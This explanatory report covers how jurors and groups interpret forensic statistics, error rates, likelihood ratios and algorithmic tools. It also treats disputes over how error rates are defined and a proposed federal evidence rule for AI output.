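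Showing more figures does not always help. Rechkemmer and Yin gave people a stated accuracy, an observed accuracy and a confidence score, and the observed accuracy, based on just 20 dates, had by far the most influence on what they did. However, Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a summary of research on jurors, advises experts who testify about violence risk to use several formats so that jurors don't overestimate the risk. A reasonable compromise for a risk tool would be to start with the number that answers the reader's question and put the full counts underneath.

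Someone also has to choose which number to report, and a developer has an interest in that choice. "70% accurate", "a 30% false positive rate" and "63% of flags are wrong" are all true of the example tool, but a reader given only one of them cannot work out the other two.

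## What do jurors make of error rates and likelihood ratios?

Mock jurors give familiar forensic evidence less weight when they learn its error rate, but they barely distinguish a large likelihood ratio from an enormous one. Some also mistake the ratio for the odds that the defendant is guilty. Most of this research uses lay volunteers who read a short account of a trial and decide alone.

### What the jury hears

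An expert can describe one finding to a jury in several ways. Fingerprint examiners traditionally say that two prints came from the same finger, that they did not, or that the comparison was inconclusive. DNA analysts usually give a number. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, tested three ways of expressing the strength of a match, using a fictional case in which an attacker left DNA on a bathroom tap. In the weaker version of the evidence, the expert gave one of these:

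- a match probability: about one person in 100 has a DNA profile consistent with the sample
- a likelihood ratio: the results are 100 times more likely if the DNA came from the defendant than if it came from a randomly chosen person
- a verbal label: the evidence offers "moderate support" for the hypothesis that the DNA came from the defendant

A match probability of 1 in 100 and a likelihood ratio of 100 are equivalent when the sample is good and comes from one person. If the defendant left the sample, the probability of a match is 1. If someone else did, it is 0.01, and the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.01, or 100. With a mixture, parts of the defendant's profile may be missing even if the defendant contributed, so the first probability falls below 1. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, point out that a match probability leaves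 this out, so the expert should give the whole ratio.

Forensic bodies have drawn up scales that assign verbal labels to likelihood ratios. On one British scale, a ratio between 10 and 100 is "moderate support" and a ratio above a million is "extremely strong". The jury may also hear an error rate for the method, the laboratory or the examiner.

### Mistaking the ratio for the odds of guilt

People can easily mistake "the results are 100 times more likely if the DNA came from the defendant" for "it is 100 times more likely that the DNA came from the defendant". The second statement follows from the first only if the odds were even before the DNA test.

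Researchers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy when a juror then treats those odds as the odds of guilt. That requires a further assumption, because someone could have touched the tap without committing the crime.

Estimates of how common the mistake is depend on how researchers test for it. Thompson and Newman asked 541 US volunteers whether several statements correctly interpreted the expert's testimony. Two statements contained the fallacy, and 86% of people who had read a likelihood ratio accepted at least one of them, compared with 78% for match probabilities and 26% for verbal labels. In a similar test by Bali and colleagues, the figures were 93% for likelihood ratios, 74% for match probabilities and 84% for verbal labels.

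Professionals make the mistake too. Morrison and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which Taroni and Aitken showed forensic-medicine students and criminal justice professionals fallacious statements from real cases. The students accepted them 69% of the time and the professionals 15%. Morrison and colleagues also cite R v T, a 2010 ruling in which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales misunderstood what likelihood ratios mean.

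The highest of these rates probably exaggerate the problem, because the fallacious statement uses almost the same words as the testimony and a hurried reader could accept it as a fair summary. Other researchers have asked people for their odds before and after the evidence and counted those whose final odds equalled the likelihood ratio. By this measure, 2% to 9% of the former jurors and jury-pool members in a 2002 study by Nance and Morris made the mistake. The rate was 17% in a 2025 experiment by Thompson and colleagues, which showed people videos of an expert comparing voices. With an explanation of what a likelihood ratio means, the rate was 13%, but the researchers did not regard the difference as evidence that the explanation helped.

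### Does a bigger ratio carry more weight?

Asking people for their odds before and after they hear the evidence also shows that they can undervalue it. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the likelihood ratio a person effectively used. Someone who moves from one-to-four odds to even odds, for example, has treated the evidence as having a ratio of four. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that when an expert stated a ratio of one million, the median ratio people used was often below ten. This is hard to reconcile with defence lawyers' reports that jurors treat huge ratios as certainty, though a median could miss a few jurors who respond that way.

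People also respond unevenly to differences in the size of likelihood ratios. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, ratios of 5 and 55 had about the same effect, while ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000 had a larger effect that was about the same for all three. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people treat ratios as either small or large, with the dividing line somewhere between 100 and 450. One earlier result doesn't fit this idea. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) describes a 2018 study of fingerprint software in which Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich found no significant difference in people's judgements across ratios from 10 to 100,000.

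Some of the apparent underweighting comes from the way researchers ask the question. If people must give their estimates as whole-number percentages between 1% and 99%, the largest change they can report, from 1% before the evidence to 99% after it, implies a likelihood ratio of only 9,801. Many studies also asked about guilt even though the expert's ratio concerned only the source of a sample.

Some of it is also sensible. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, the expert conceded that the stated strength of the evidence accounted only for coincidental matches, not for laboratory mistakes or planted evidence. Thompson and Newman asked participants how likely each of these three things was, then used each person's answers to calculate how far that person should have changed their mind. By that standard, people gave the DNA evidence about the right weight but gave too little to a shoeprint,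 even though the expert described both with the same numbers. When the forensic test was inconclusive, 3.6% would have convicted, compared with 24% after an incriminating DNA result and 10% after an incriminating shoeprint result.

The wording also mattered. Conviction rates were significantly higher with stronger DNA evidence (one million rather than 100) only when the expert gave a match probability. With a ratio or a verbal label, verdicts did not detectably differ, although people's estimates of guilt varied with the strength of the evidence in all three formats.

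Koehler found in 2001 that the form of a match probability affects how people interpret it. Rogers and Vanderplas report that people were less likely to believe a suspect was the source of DNA when they read a frequency than when they read the same number as a probability. More people could also work out how many others in a population of 500,000 would match when they read a frequency (61%) than when they read a probability (42%). A frequency makes it easier to imagine other people who match, which helps the defendant. In the studies of violence risk, frequencies probably brought violent patients to mind, which counted against the person being judged.

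Verbal labels avoid large numbers but can backfire when the evidence is weak. In a 2014 study by Martire and colleagues, 64% of people who read that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support for guilt became less inclined to think the defendant guilty. Only 13% of those given a numerical ratio did. Showing people the whole verbal scale reduced the rate for verbal labels from 64% to 32%, presumably because they could see that even the lowest label counted against the defendant.

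### Why errors limit the value of a match

A juror may be right to discount a very large likelihood ratio if it leaves out the chance of a laboratory error. *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* (Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, 2003) shows that even rare laboratory errors can matter far more than the chance of a coincidental match.

Suppose that a laboratory is certain to report a match if the defendant is the source. If the defendant is not the source, it can report a match for two reasons. The defendant may happen to share the profile, which has probability *m*. Otherwise, the laboratory may wrongly report a match between different profiles, which it does at a false positive rate of *f*. The likelihood ratio for a reported match is therefore:

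ratio = 1 / (*m* + *f* × (1 − *m*))

If *m* is one in a million and *f* is one in 1,000, the bottom line is 0.000001 + 0.000999999, or about 0.001001. The ratio is 999, not a million. Rarer profiles barely help:

| Chance of a coincidental match | No false positives | 1 in 10,000 tests | 1 in 1,000 tests | 1 in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 909 | 500 | 91 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 9,901 | 999 | 100 |
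| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 is still strong evidence against someone police already had good reason to suspect. But if police found the defendant by searching a large database, the odds beforehand might be one in 1,000. If the false positive rate was also one in 1,000, a one-in-a-billion match would then leave the odds about even.

Timothy Durham's case shows how such an error can happen. An Oklahoma jury convicted Durham of rape in 1993 after hearing about a DNA match, despite eleven alibi witnesses. The laboratory had not fully separated the victim's DNA from the rapist's and had read the mixture as one person's profile, which happened to match Durham's. Later tests excluded Durham, and he left prison in 1997.

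Thompson, Taroni and Aitken used false positive rates from one in 100 to one in 10,000 as plausible illustrations rather than measurements of any laboratory. They observed that courts often refused to admit a DNA match without a match probability, but no court had rejected a match for lack of a valid error rate. Proficiency tests gave only a rough idea of the false positive rate, because analysts usually knew they were being tested and the samples could be easier than those in real cases. The rate also varies with the circumstances; for example, a laboratory is less likely to swap two samples if it tests them years apart.

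The formula assumes that the laboratory reports either a match or no match, so it needs adapting for DNA-mixture software. The software can report a ratio of any size, so there is no false positive rate until someone decides how high a ratio must be to count as a match. Morrison and colleagues object to such cut-offs because a tiny difference in the data can turn a match into a non-match. It would also be a mistake to use the error rate for a low cut-off when the reported ratio is much higher. If one non-contributor in 1,000 gets a ratio above 1, most of those ratios may be small, and the rate would be little help in judging a reported ratio of a million.

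The same reasoning still applies if the error rate measures how often mistakes produce ratios of about the size reported. Software cannot detect that someone swapped two samples before the analysis. If such mistakes gave non-contributors a ratio of about a million once in every 1,000 cases, a reported ratio of a million would be worth at most about 1,000. To estimate the reported ratio's real value, a laboratory would have to test known samples and compare how often contributors and non-contributors get ratios of that size.

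### When does an error rate change the verdict?

In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) tested whether jurors take error rates into account. Online, 897 lay people read about a convenience store robbery in which only forensic evidence linked the defendant to the crime. The evidence was either a fingerprint comparison, which most people know about, or a voice comparison, a newer technique. The expert either identified the defendant outright or gave a likelihood ratio. The judge's instructions were either generic or included information about error rates. Each participant read one of the eight combinations and voted on guilt.

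The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times as high with fingerprint evidence as with voice evidence. Information about error rates cut those odds by about two thirds for fingerprints but had no such effect for voices. If 60% of people would otherwise have convicted, for example, a reduction of that size would lower that to about 32%.

Garrett and colleagues conclude that jurors adjust the weight they give forensic evidence according to how reliable they already think it is. Someone who assumes that fingerprint examiners never make mistakes learns more from an error rate than someone who already doubts voice comparison. This explanation is plausible, but jurors also cast fewer guilty votes on the voice evidence to begin with, which makes a further fall harder to detect.

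The type of conclusion also mattered. Garrett and colleagues report that the error-rate instruction did not reduce guilty verdicts when the fingerprint expert gave a likelihood ratio. Perhaps a ratio already sounds less certain than an identification, so the instruction adds little. But the formula above shows that an error rate can greatly reduce the value of a large ratio, so jurors who ignore the error rate may be making a serious mistake.

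People do seem to respond to figures on an individual examiner. In *The Impact of Proficiency Testing Information and Error Aversions*, Mitchell and Garrett (2019) gave a nationally representative sample of US adults a hypothetical case with fingerprint evidence and varied what they read about the examiner's proficiency test. People seemed to assume that an examiner was proficient unless they learned otherwise. That assumption is risky because error rates varied widely in the two decades of fingerprint proficiency data that Garrett and Mitchell examined, according to the University of Virginia School of Law.

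*Perceived Reliability of Fingerprint Evidence*, an analysis of one of Garrett's datasets, found that people rated evidence as more reliable when the examiner had a low error rate. Whether the errors were false positives, false negatives or a mixture made no significant difference, though it should have made a large one. Suppose one examiner wrongly declares a match in 10% of comparisons between different people's prints and misses 1% of true matches. A match from this examiner has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.10, or about 10. If the two error rates were swapped, the ratio would be 0.90 / 0.01, or 90. Jurors who consider only how many mistakes an examiner makes would treat these two matches as equally strong.

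Jurors' verdicts also depend on which wrong verdict they fear more. Most of the online volunteers in the robbery experiment worried about convicting an innocent person, and those who did were less likely to vote guilty. But in the national sample, Mitchell and Garrett found that the largest group considered a false acquittal just as bad as a false conviction, and a sizable minority considered it worse. Online volunteers may therefore be more reluctant to convict than the public from which courts draw juries.

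### Adding an algorithm to the testimony

Rogers and Vanderplas studied how jurors respond when an algorithm supports a human examiner. Firearms examiners compare the scratches that a gun barrel leaves on bullets and judge by eye whether the scratches are similar enough to conclude that the bullets came from the same gun. The algorithm compares 3D scans of the scratches and produces a score from 0 to 1, where higher scores indicate the same gun.

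In one study, 569 US volunteers read a transcript from an attempted robbery trial. The only evidence was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun from the defendant's car. Everyone read the examiner's testimony, which reported a match, no match or an inconclusive result. About half also read that an algorithm supported the examiner's conclusion, along with testimony from someone who had helped develop the algorithm. Some versions included pictures. The participants did not discuss the case with one another.

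Adding the algorithm made no clear difference to how reliable, credible or scientific people found the evidence. But this is weak evidence that algorithms have no effect, because the ratings had almost no room to rise. Across all versions, 508 of the 569 participants (89%) rated the examiner's comparison in the top two categories of a seven-point reliability scale. Rogers and Vanderplas suggest giving jurors more reason for doubt in future experiments, for example by including error rates or wrongful convictions based on firearms evidence.

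Participants' other answers varied more. When the examiner reported a match, 62% voted to convict, compared with 7% when the result was inconclusive and 5% when the bullets did not match. Their estimates of the chances that the defendant was guilty and that the gun was used in the crime also varied with the examiner's conclusion, but depended little on whether the algorithm was present. Participants did not seem to mistake the algorithm's score for the probability that the defendant was involved.

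Many participants also distinguished the source of the bullet from the identity of the robber. Those who read about a match but voted not to convict estimated, on average, a 76% chance that the gun had been used and a 60% chance that the defendant had committed the crime. The distinction is sensible, since finding a gun in someone's car does not prove who fired it.

People felt they understood the algorithm less well than the examiner's method. Among those who read about both, 61% rated their understanding of the algorithm in the top two points of a five-point scale, and 81% did so for the examiner's method. Their confidence in the evidence was still high. But the algorithm always agreed with the examiner, so the experiment does not show which one jurors would believe if the two disagreed.

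## What happens when two sides dispute the error rate?

A prosecutor and a defence lawyer can quote very different error rates from the same test of a tool without either miscalculating. They may disagree about which outputs count as errors or which cases belong in the denominator. US courts let the parties argue about both, but the usual legal standards don't determine which definition is right.

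### One hundred searches

Jin and Salehi report a dispute over whether the wrong faces on a candidate list count as errors. As an invented example, suppose that police run 100 facial recognition searches, each returning ten candidates. In 80 searches, the person they want is in the database. The software ranks that person first in 60 of these and lower on the list in 12, and leaves them off in eight. In the other 20 searches, the person isn't in the database, so every candidate is wrong.

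The lists contain 1,000 faces in total, 72 of them right and 928 wrong. If the database holds a million photographs, the software made 100 million comparisons to produce the lists.

| What counts as an error | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The right person is in the database but not ranked first | 20 of 80 searches | 25% |
| The right person is in the database but not in the top ten | 8 of 80 searches | 10% |
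| A wrong person ranks first | 40 of 100 searches | 40% |
| A face on a list is wrong | 928 of 1,000 faces | 93% |
| A comparison puts a wrong face on a list | 928 of 100 million comparisons | 0.0009% |

A prosecutor could reasonably quote the 10%, because the list is meant to give an officer faces to check, and the right face is still useful in fifth place. The defence could reasonably answer that an officer who starts at the top of the list starts with the wrong person 40% of the time.

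The two most extreme figures are the least informative. Every list of ten contains at least nine wrong faces, however good the software is, so the 93% could never fall below 90%. The 0.0009% is equally uninformative, because a program that picked ten faces at random would put about 1,000 wrong faces on the lists and still have an error rate of only 0.001%.

These figures all leave out the officer, who compares the faces by eye and sometimes edits the photograph before running the search. Suppose officers pick the right person from 60 of the lists, a wrong person from 15, and nobody from the other 25. Then 15 of their 75 picks, or 20%, are wrong. This error rate is the most relevant one for someone whom police are about to put in a lineup, and testing the software alone can't measure it.

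### Is "inconclusive" an error?

Firearms examiners and their critics have a similar dispute about real tests. An examiner who compares two bullets or two ejected cartridge cases can report an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* points out that the error rate would be simple to calculate if examiners could give only the first two answers, because each is either right or wrong.

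Suppose that examiners compare 1,000 pairs of bullets from different guns. They correctly eliminate 590 pairs, wrongly identify 10 and call 400 inconclusive:

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| Leave them out | 10 of 600 | 1.7% |
| Count them as errors | 410 of 1,000 | 41% |

A large share of inconclusive answers would not be unusual. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports on 173 volunteer examiners who made 8,640 comparisons. It estimates the false positive rate at 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases, and the false negative rate at 2.87% and 1.87% respectively. *A call for open science in forensics* criticises a study known as Ames II, which appears to be the same one, because well over 40% of its comparisons ended in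 an inconclusive answer. For bullets, the treatment of these answers could change the false positive rate many times over, which is much more than the statistical uncertainty (the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.3% to 1.4%).

The critics mainly argue that an examiner can make fewer errors without getting any better at comparing bullets. An examiner in effect has two thresholds, one for how similar the marks must be to report an identification and one for how different they must be to report an elimination. Moving them further apart leads to fewer errors and more inconclusive answers. An examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would make no errors under the first definition in the table.

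The other side replies that "inconclusive" is often the right answer. Bullets from real crimes may be too damaged to support a conclusion, and an examiner who had to choose anyway would make more mistakes. *Blind testing in firearms* describes a programme that tests examiners without their knowledge. The paper compares an inconclusive answer to the detection limit of a toxicology test, below which the method cannot measure a substance. But it also recommends investigating inconclusive answers on test items that were meant to have a definite answer, since they may reveal a fault in the process.

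The remaining problem is deciding which inconclusive answers are justified. In one commercial proficiency test of firearms examiners, almost half the responses were inconclusive. The examiners' professional association accepts in a report that such answers can be wrong, and tells laboratories to check whether they were appropriate. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* objects that the report gives no criteria for that check.

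Handwriting examiners have had the same argument. Kukucka accused one study of calling inconclusive answers "neither correct nor incorrect" while in effect counting them as correct. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) responded in *Reply to Kukucka* that they had counted these answers as neither errors nor correct answers, and that they had also published the rate Kukucka preferred. Both descriptions are fair if the inconclusive answers stay in the total used to calculate the error rate. In the bullet example, 1% of answers are wrong, 59% are right and 40% are inconclusive. A reader who sees only the 1% will probably assume that the other 99% were right.

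When a juror has heard an examiner report an identification, there is a good case for including inconclusive answers in the total without counting them as errors. The likelihood ratio depends on the share of all comparisons that end in an identification. Suppose examiners compare 1,000 same-gun pairs and report 700 identifications, 20 eliminations and 280 inconclusives. Suppose also that they report identifications for 1% of different-gun pairs and inconclusives for 40%. An identification then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.01, or 70. An inconclusive answer has a ratio of 0.28 / 0.40, or 0.7, so counting it as a false positive would treat evidence that slightly favours the defendant as a mistaken identification.

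The critics still have a strong argument that the test may not resemble real work. Examiners who know they are being tested may call a pair inconclusive that they would have identified in a real case. Suppose that in real cases they gave a firm answer for all 400 doubtful different-gun pairs and wrongly identified 5% of them. That would add 20 false identifications to the original 10 and triple the false positive rate to 3%, which would limit the likelihood ratio for an identification to at most about 33. Blind testing is the obvious way to find out whether this happens.

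### Getting the argument into court

*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) describes two main tests that US judges use to decide whether a jury may hear expert evidence. Under the *Daubert* test, a judge considers whether anyone has tested the method, its known or potential error rate, peer review, the standards that control its use, and how widely scientists accept it. Under the *Frye* test, which some states use, a judge considers only whether the method is generally accepted in its field, so the error rate matters only if it affects that acceptance.

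Both tests let in a lot of imperfect evidence. Courts generally trust jurors to discount weak evidence instead of keeping it from them, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's decision to admit it. A defence lawyer who loses the argument about error rates before the judge may therefore have to make it again before the jury.

The defence needs information to dispute the error rate. Prosecutors must disclose some material before trial, and the defence can ask a court to order the developer to hand over more. Defendants also have a constitutional right to cross-examine the witnesses against them, but courts and scholars disagree about how far this applies to software. Abebe and colleagues point out that even the source code may not help much. Reading it can uncover programming mistakes, but someone has to run the program on samples with known answers to find out how often it is wrong.

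Published studies are a partial substitute, though the people who conduct them often have a stake in the result. The chief executive of the company that makes TrueAllele, a DNA-mixture program, co-authored seven of eight validation studies of the program, and the eighth includes thanks to that executive and two employees for their help.

The defence can also cite a 2016 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). According to Abebe and colleagues, PCAST held that a forensic method is not valid until empirical tests have produced sound estimates of its accuracy. It also recommended judging many methods by how often they wrongly include someone. That recommendation supports the defence's emphasis on false positives, but it would not settle the facial recognition dispute, because the two sides could still disagree about whether being on a list of ten counts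 as being included.

### Letting the defence set the test

Abebe and colleagues propose a procedure they call robust adversarial testing, in which the defence chooses both the test cases and the measure of error. They are concerned that an average over many kinds of case can hide failure on the kind that matters to the defendant. Suppose a DNA program is right on 99% of two-person mixtures and 80% of five-person mixtures. If a validation study uses 950 two-person mixtures and 50 five-person mixtures, the program's overall accuracy will be about 98%, but the relevant figure for a defendant whose case depends on a five-person mixture is 80%.

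In their notation, *A* is the tool, *Q* is a group of test cases and *F* is the set of groups that the defence selects. The tool passes if:

check(*A*, *Q*) = Pass, for every *Q* in *F*

The check might require a false positive rate below 1%. The defence also sets this limit, ideally with guidance from researchers in the field. The tool must pass the check for every group, so failing for one group means it fails overall.

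To choose the groups, the defence lists features of the case sample, such as the number of contributors and the amount of DNA, and looks for test samples that share one or more of them. If the case sample contained 100 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, one group might be all the test samples with 95 to 105 picograms. A narrower group might include only those that also have the same number of contributors. The rules of evidence limit these choices, since a court can exclude results from irrelevant samples.

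This approach would show when an average is unsuitable, but it could also cause good software to fail. One review lists more than 20 features that affect how well DNA-mixture programs work. With 20 features, a sample could be matched on 190 different pairs or 1,140 different sets of three. If a sound program had a 5% chance of failing on any one group through bad luck, and the groups were independent, it would have a 64% chance of failing on at least one of 20 groups.

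Data would also be limited. One public database has several hundred mixtures, so a group matched on several features would contain very few. Under the proposal, a tool fails if a group is too small to estimate its performance with confidence. Abebe and colleagues argue that missing data may itself show that nobody has validated the tool enough. That is a fair objection to using a tool on an unusual sample, but a prosecutor could reply that almost any tool fails if the groups are narrow enough. Abebe and colleagues accept that overly specific demands could rule out all statistical software.

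The two sides would then dispute the choice of groups instead of the error rate. A judge may find this easier to resolve, because deciding whether a test sample resembles the one in the case takes less statistical knowledge than choosing between two definitions of an error.

### A federal rule for AI evidence

The reliability requirements for experts do not clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by a witness who ran the search but does not know how the system works. The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the version published in August 2025 covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of simple scientific instruments.

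The proposal drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings, according to the committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. They disagreed about whether AI output should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it.

The committee's revised draft, from May 2026, applies only to artificial intelligence. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could rely on other proof, such as validation studies showing a low rate of error. The other side would have to receive notice before trial. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges would be expected to ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether the opposing side can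 get access to it.

These questions overlap with the first half of Abebe and colleagues' proposal, choosing relevant test cases. The note helps little with the second half, choosing a measure, because it does not define a "low rate of error". In the 100-search example, a prosecutor could still quote 0.0009% as the error rate and a defence lawyer 40%.

The rule is not in force and may never be. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. In June, the committee's parent body sent the rule back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether it needed the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider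 project on AI evidence.

The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin prefers a different solution, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, then use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit. The committee thought the hearsay rule was a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

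The committee has the same worry about trials. Even if a judge properly admits AI output, jurors may find it harder to weigh than testimony from an expert who has to answer questions. The draft note therefore suggests that judges consider telling jurors that the output can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

### What would jurors do with two rates?

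Trusting jurors to weigh the evidence assumes they can learn from the dispute. An opposing expert might help them see which error rate is relevant to their question, or might just make them doubt both experts. The two effects are easy to confuse because either could reduce convictions.

In the robbery experiment by Garrett, Crozier and Grady, the judge, who has no side in the case, provided the error-rate information that reduced guilty votes on fingerprint evidence. Jurors might give the same information less weight if it came from an expert hired by the defence, particularly if a prosecution expert then disputed it.

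Jurors may also not notice that the two sides define the error rate differently. In the data on fingerprint examiners, people responded to how many errors an examiner made but not to whether the errors were false positives or false negatives. Jurors who heard "10%" from one side and "40%" from the other might similarly treat them as competing estimates of the same rate and settle somewhere in between. The midpoint would be meaningless, because the 10% is a share of the 80 searches for people in the database and the 40% is a share of all 100 searches. An expert who showed the jury the counts behind both figures would probably help jurors more than one who only attacked the other side's percentage.

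An experiment could test the effect of a dispute by describing the same 100 searches to every volunteer, then telling some of them one error rate, others two rival rates, and the rest two rates with an explanation of the difference. Volunteers would then estimate how likely the first face on a list is to be the right person. The correct answer is 60%, so the researchers could tell whether the dispute had made people better informed or only more suspicious.

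## Does group discussion correct misreadings?

Group discussion does not reliably correct mistakes about a tool. In the most direct comparison, groups followed a risk tool more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were not significantly more accurate. Discussion did help mock jurors tell strong science from weak, but mostly when a lawyer had already pointed out the flaws. The participants were online volunteers and students, and none of these experiments asked a group to interpret an error rate or a likelihood ratio.

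### What a group can add

Suppose three people each have a 70% chance of judging a case correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right if all three are right (0.7³, or 34.3%) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%), for a total of about 78%. The vote is right more often than any one member because two people who are right can outvote one who is wrong. But if all three follow a tool that is right 65% of the time, they all make the same mistakes, and the vote is also right 65% of the time.

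Voting also improves accuracy only if members are right more often than not. Many people misread performance figures, so suppose each juror has a 30% chance of understanding what a likelihood ratio means. A majority of three would get it right only 22% of the time, which is worse than one juror alone. However, the chance that at least one juror understands it is 66% in a group of three and 88% in a group of six. Discussion could therefore do far better than a vote, provided the person who understands the figure can convince the others.

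Group discussion may not correct misreadings, because members sometimes keep quiet to avoid conflict or settle on the first answer anyone offers. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* (Cullen, Dilevski and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which up to 31% of juries focused on reaching a verdict instead of working through the evidence, which leaves fewer chances to notice a mistake. It also cites evidence that people in groups are less likely to share facts that only they know.

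### Groups with a risk score

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 US crowdworkers to predict whether real defendants from Florida would reoffend within two years. Ninety-three participants worked alone and the other 233 in 92 groups. Everyone saw eight facts about each defendant and a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS.

Participants first judged eight practice cases, then learned how well they and COMPAS had done. COMPAS got five of the eight right (62.5%), and participants averaged 63%. They then judged six more defendants without feedback and earned a 40-cent bonus for each correct answer. Group members discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

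| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55% | 58% |
| Followed COMPAS overall | 60% | 73% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but all three differences in reliance were. Groups were 13 percentage points more accurate than individuals when COMPAS was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. COMPAS was right for 57% of the defendants in the pool from which the researchers drew the cases, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Groups were about as accurate as they would have been if they had accepted every prediction.

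The group members may have had little knowledge to pool. In a pilot study, people who judged the same defendants without COMPAS were right only 47.5% of the time, and a majority vote doesn't help people who do worse than chance. Probation officers, who know more about reoffending, might gain more from talking to one another.

Discussion didn't noticeably improve people's understanding of the tool either. Chiang and colleagues asked participants how strongly each of the eight facts influenced COMPAS, then compared the answers with how closely each fact tracked its predictions. The average correlation was 0.05 for individuals and 0.10 for groups, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, so neither understood the tool well.

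Groups did have some advantages. When they correctly overruled COMPAS, members were more confident in the decision than individuals were. Individuals were also 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, while the gap for groups was about two points. But this was the only one of seven fairness measures on which groups and individuals differed significantly.

### How groups used the prediction

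Groups may have followed COMPAS more often because of how members used its prediction in discussion. In the chat logs, many discussions started from the prediction. Some members repeated it later so that nobody would overlook it, and others cited it to support their own view. Some used it as a tiebreaker: "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

The experiment's design may have encouraged this. The software posted the tool's prediction as the first message in every chat, and the group could not move on until everyone agreed. Of the 92 groups, 43 had also lost a member and had only two people left. Two people who disagree can't settle the matter by majority, so adopting the tool's prediction is an obvious way to reach agreement.

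Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the tool's prediction when members hold weak, conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member strongly disagrees. In one chat, a member was unsure about a case and noted that COMPAS predicted reoffending. Another objected that the defendant's only earlier offence was as a juvenile, and the group quickly agreed to overrule the tool. Discussion should work this way, but a confident member can also persuade a group to reject a correct prediction.

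A few groups discussed how reliable COMPAS was. One participant argued against its prediction by pointing out that it had been wrong on many of the practice cases. Other groups never mentioned the tool.

Groups whose members thought differently from one another relied on COMPAS less. In an earlier session, the researchers had measured how far a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge influenced each person's predictions. They counted a group as diverse if every pair of members leaned in opposite directions on at least one of these. The 13 diverse groups followed COMPAS 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79, but they were not reliably more accurate. Disagreement seems to have made them reject good and bad predictions alike. Part of the difference may also come from group size, because a group of two has only one pair that must differ, while a group of three has three.

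### Adding a devil's advocate

If groups accept a tool's answer too easily, it might help to have a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the prevailing view to test it. People are often unconvincing in this role because they don't believe what they are saying, and they may worry about annoying the group. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) therefore gave the role to a language model, GPT-3.5, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*.

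In the experiment, 350 people in 120 groups judged eight defendants with help from a risk model. This time, members made their own predictions before they saw the model's, then discussed each case and decided it by majority vote.

The researchers deliberately gave the risk model a blind spot by leaving Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences out of its training data. In the main task, the model predicted correctly for 37.5% of the defendants in this group and 62.5% of the others. The practice cases included no one from this group, and the model got 75% of those cases right. Participants who judged the model by that figure would have had no reason to expect it to do worse in the main task.

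The devil's advocate argued against either the risk model's prediction or the group's initial majority. It either posted three criticisms at the start or replied to members throughout. Only the version that argued against the risk model and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or about seven percentage points on a case that 60% of groups would otherwise get right.

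This is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.002 to 0.269, so the true effect could be close to zero. The researchers also compared four versions with the same control group, which raised the chance that one would look effective by luck.

The devil's advocate helped mainly with ordinary cases, although groups most needed help with defendants in the blind spot. A devil's advocate that objects to every prediction can prompt people to think again, but it doesn't show them which predictions are wrong. People who worked with the successful version of the devil's advocate gave the lowest ratings of their own performance and teamwork, although their groups were the most accurate.

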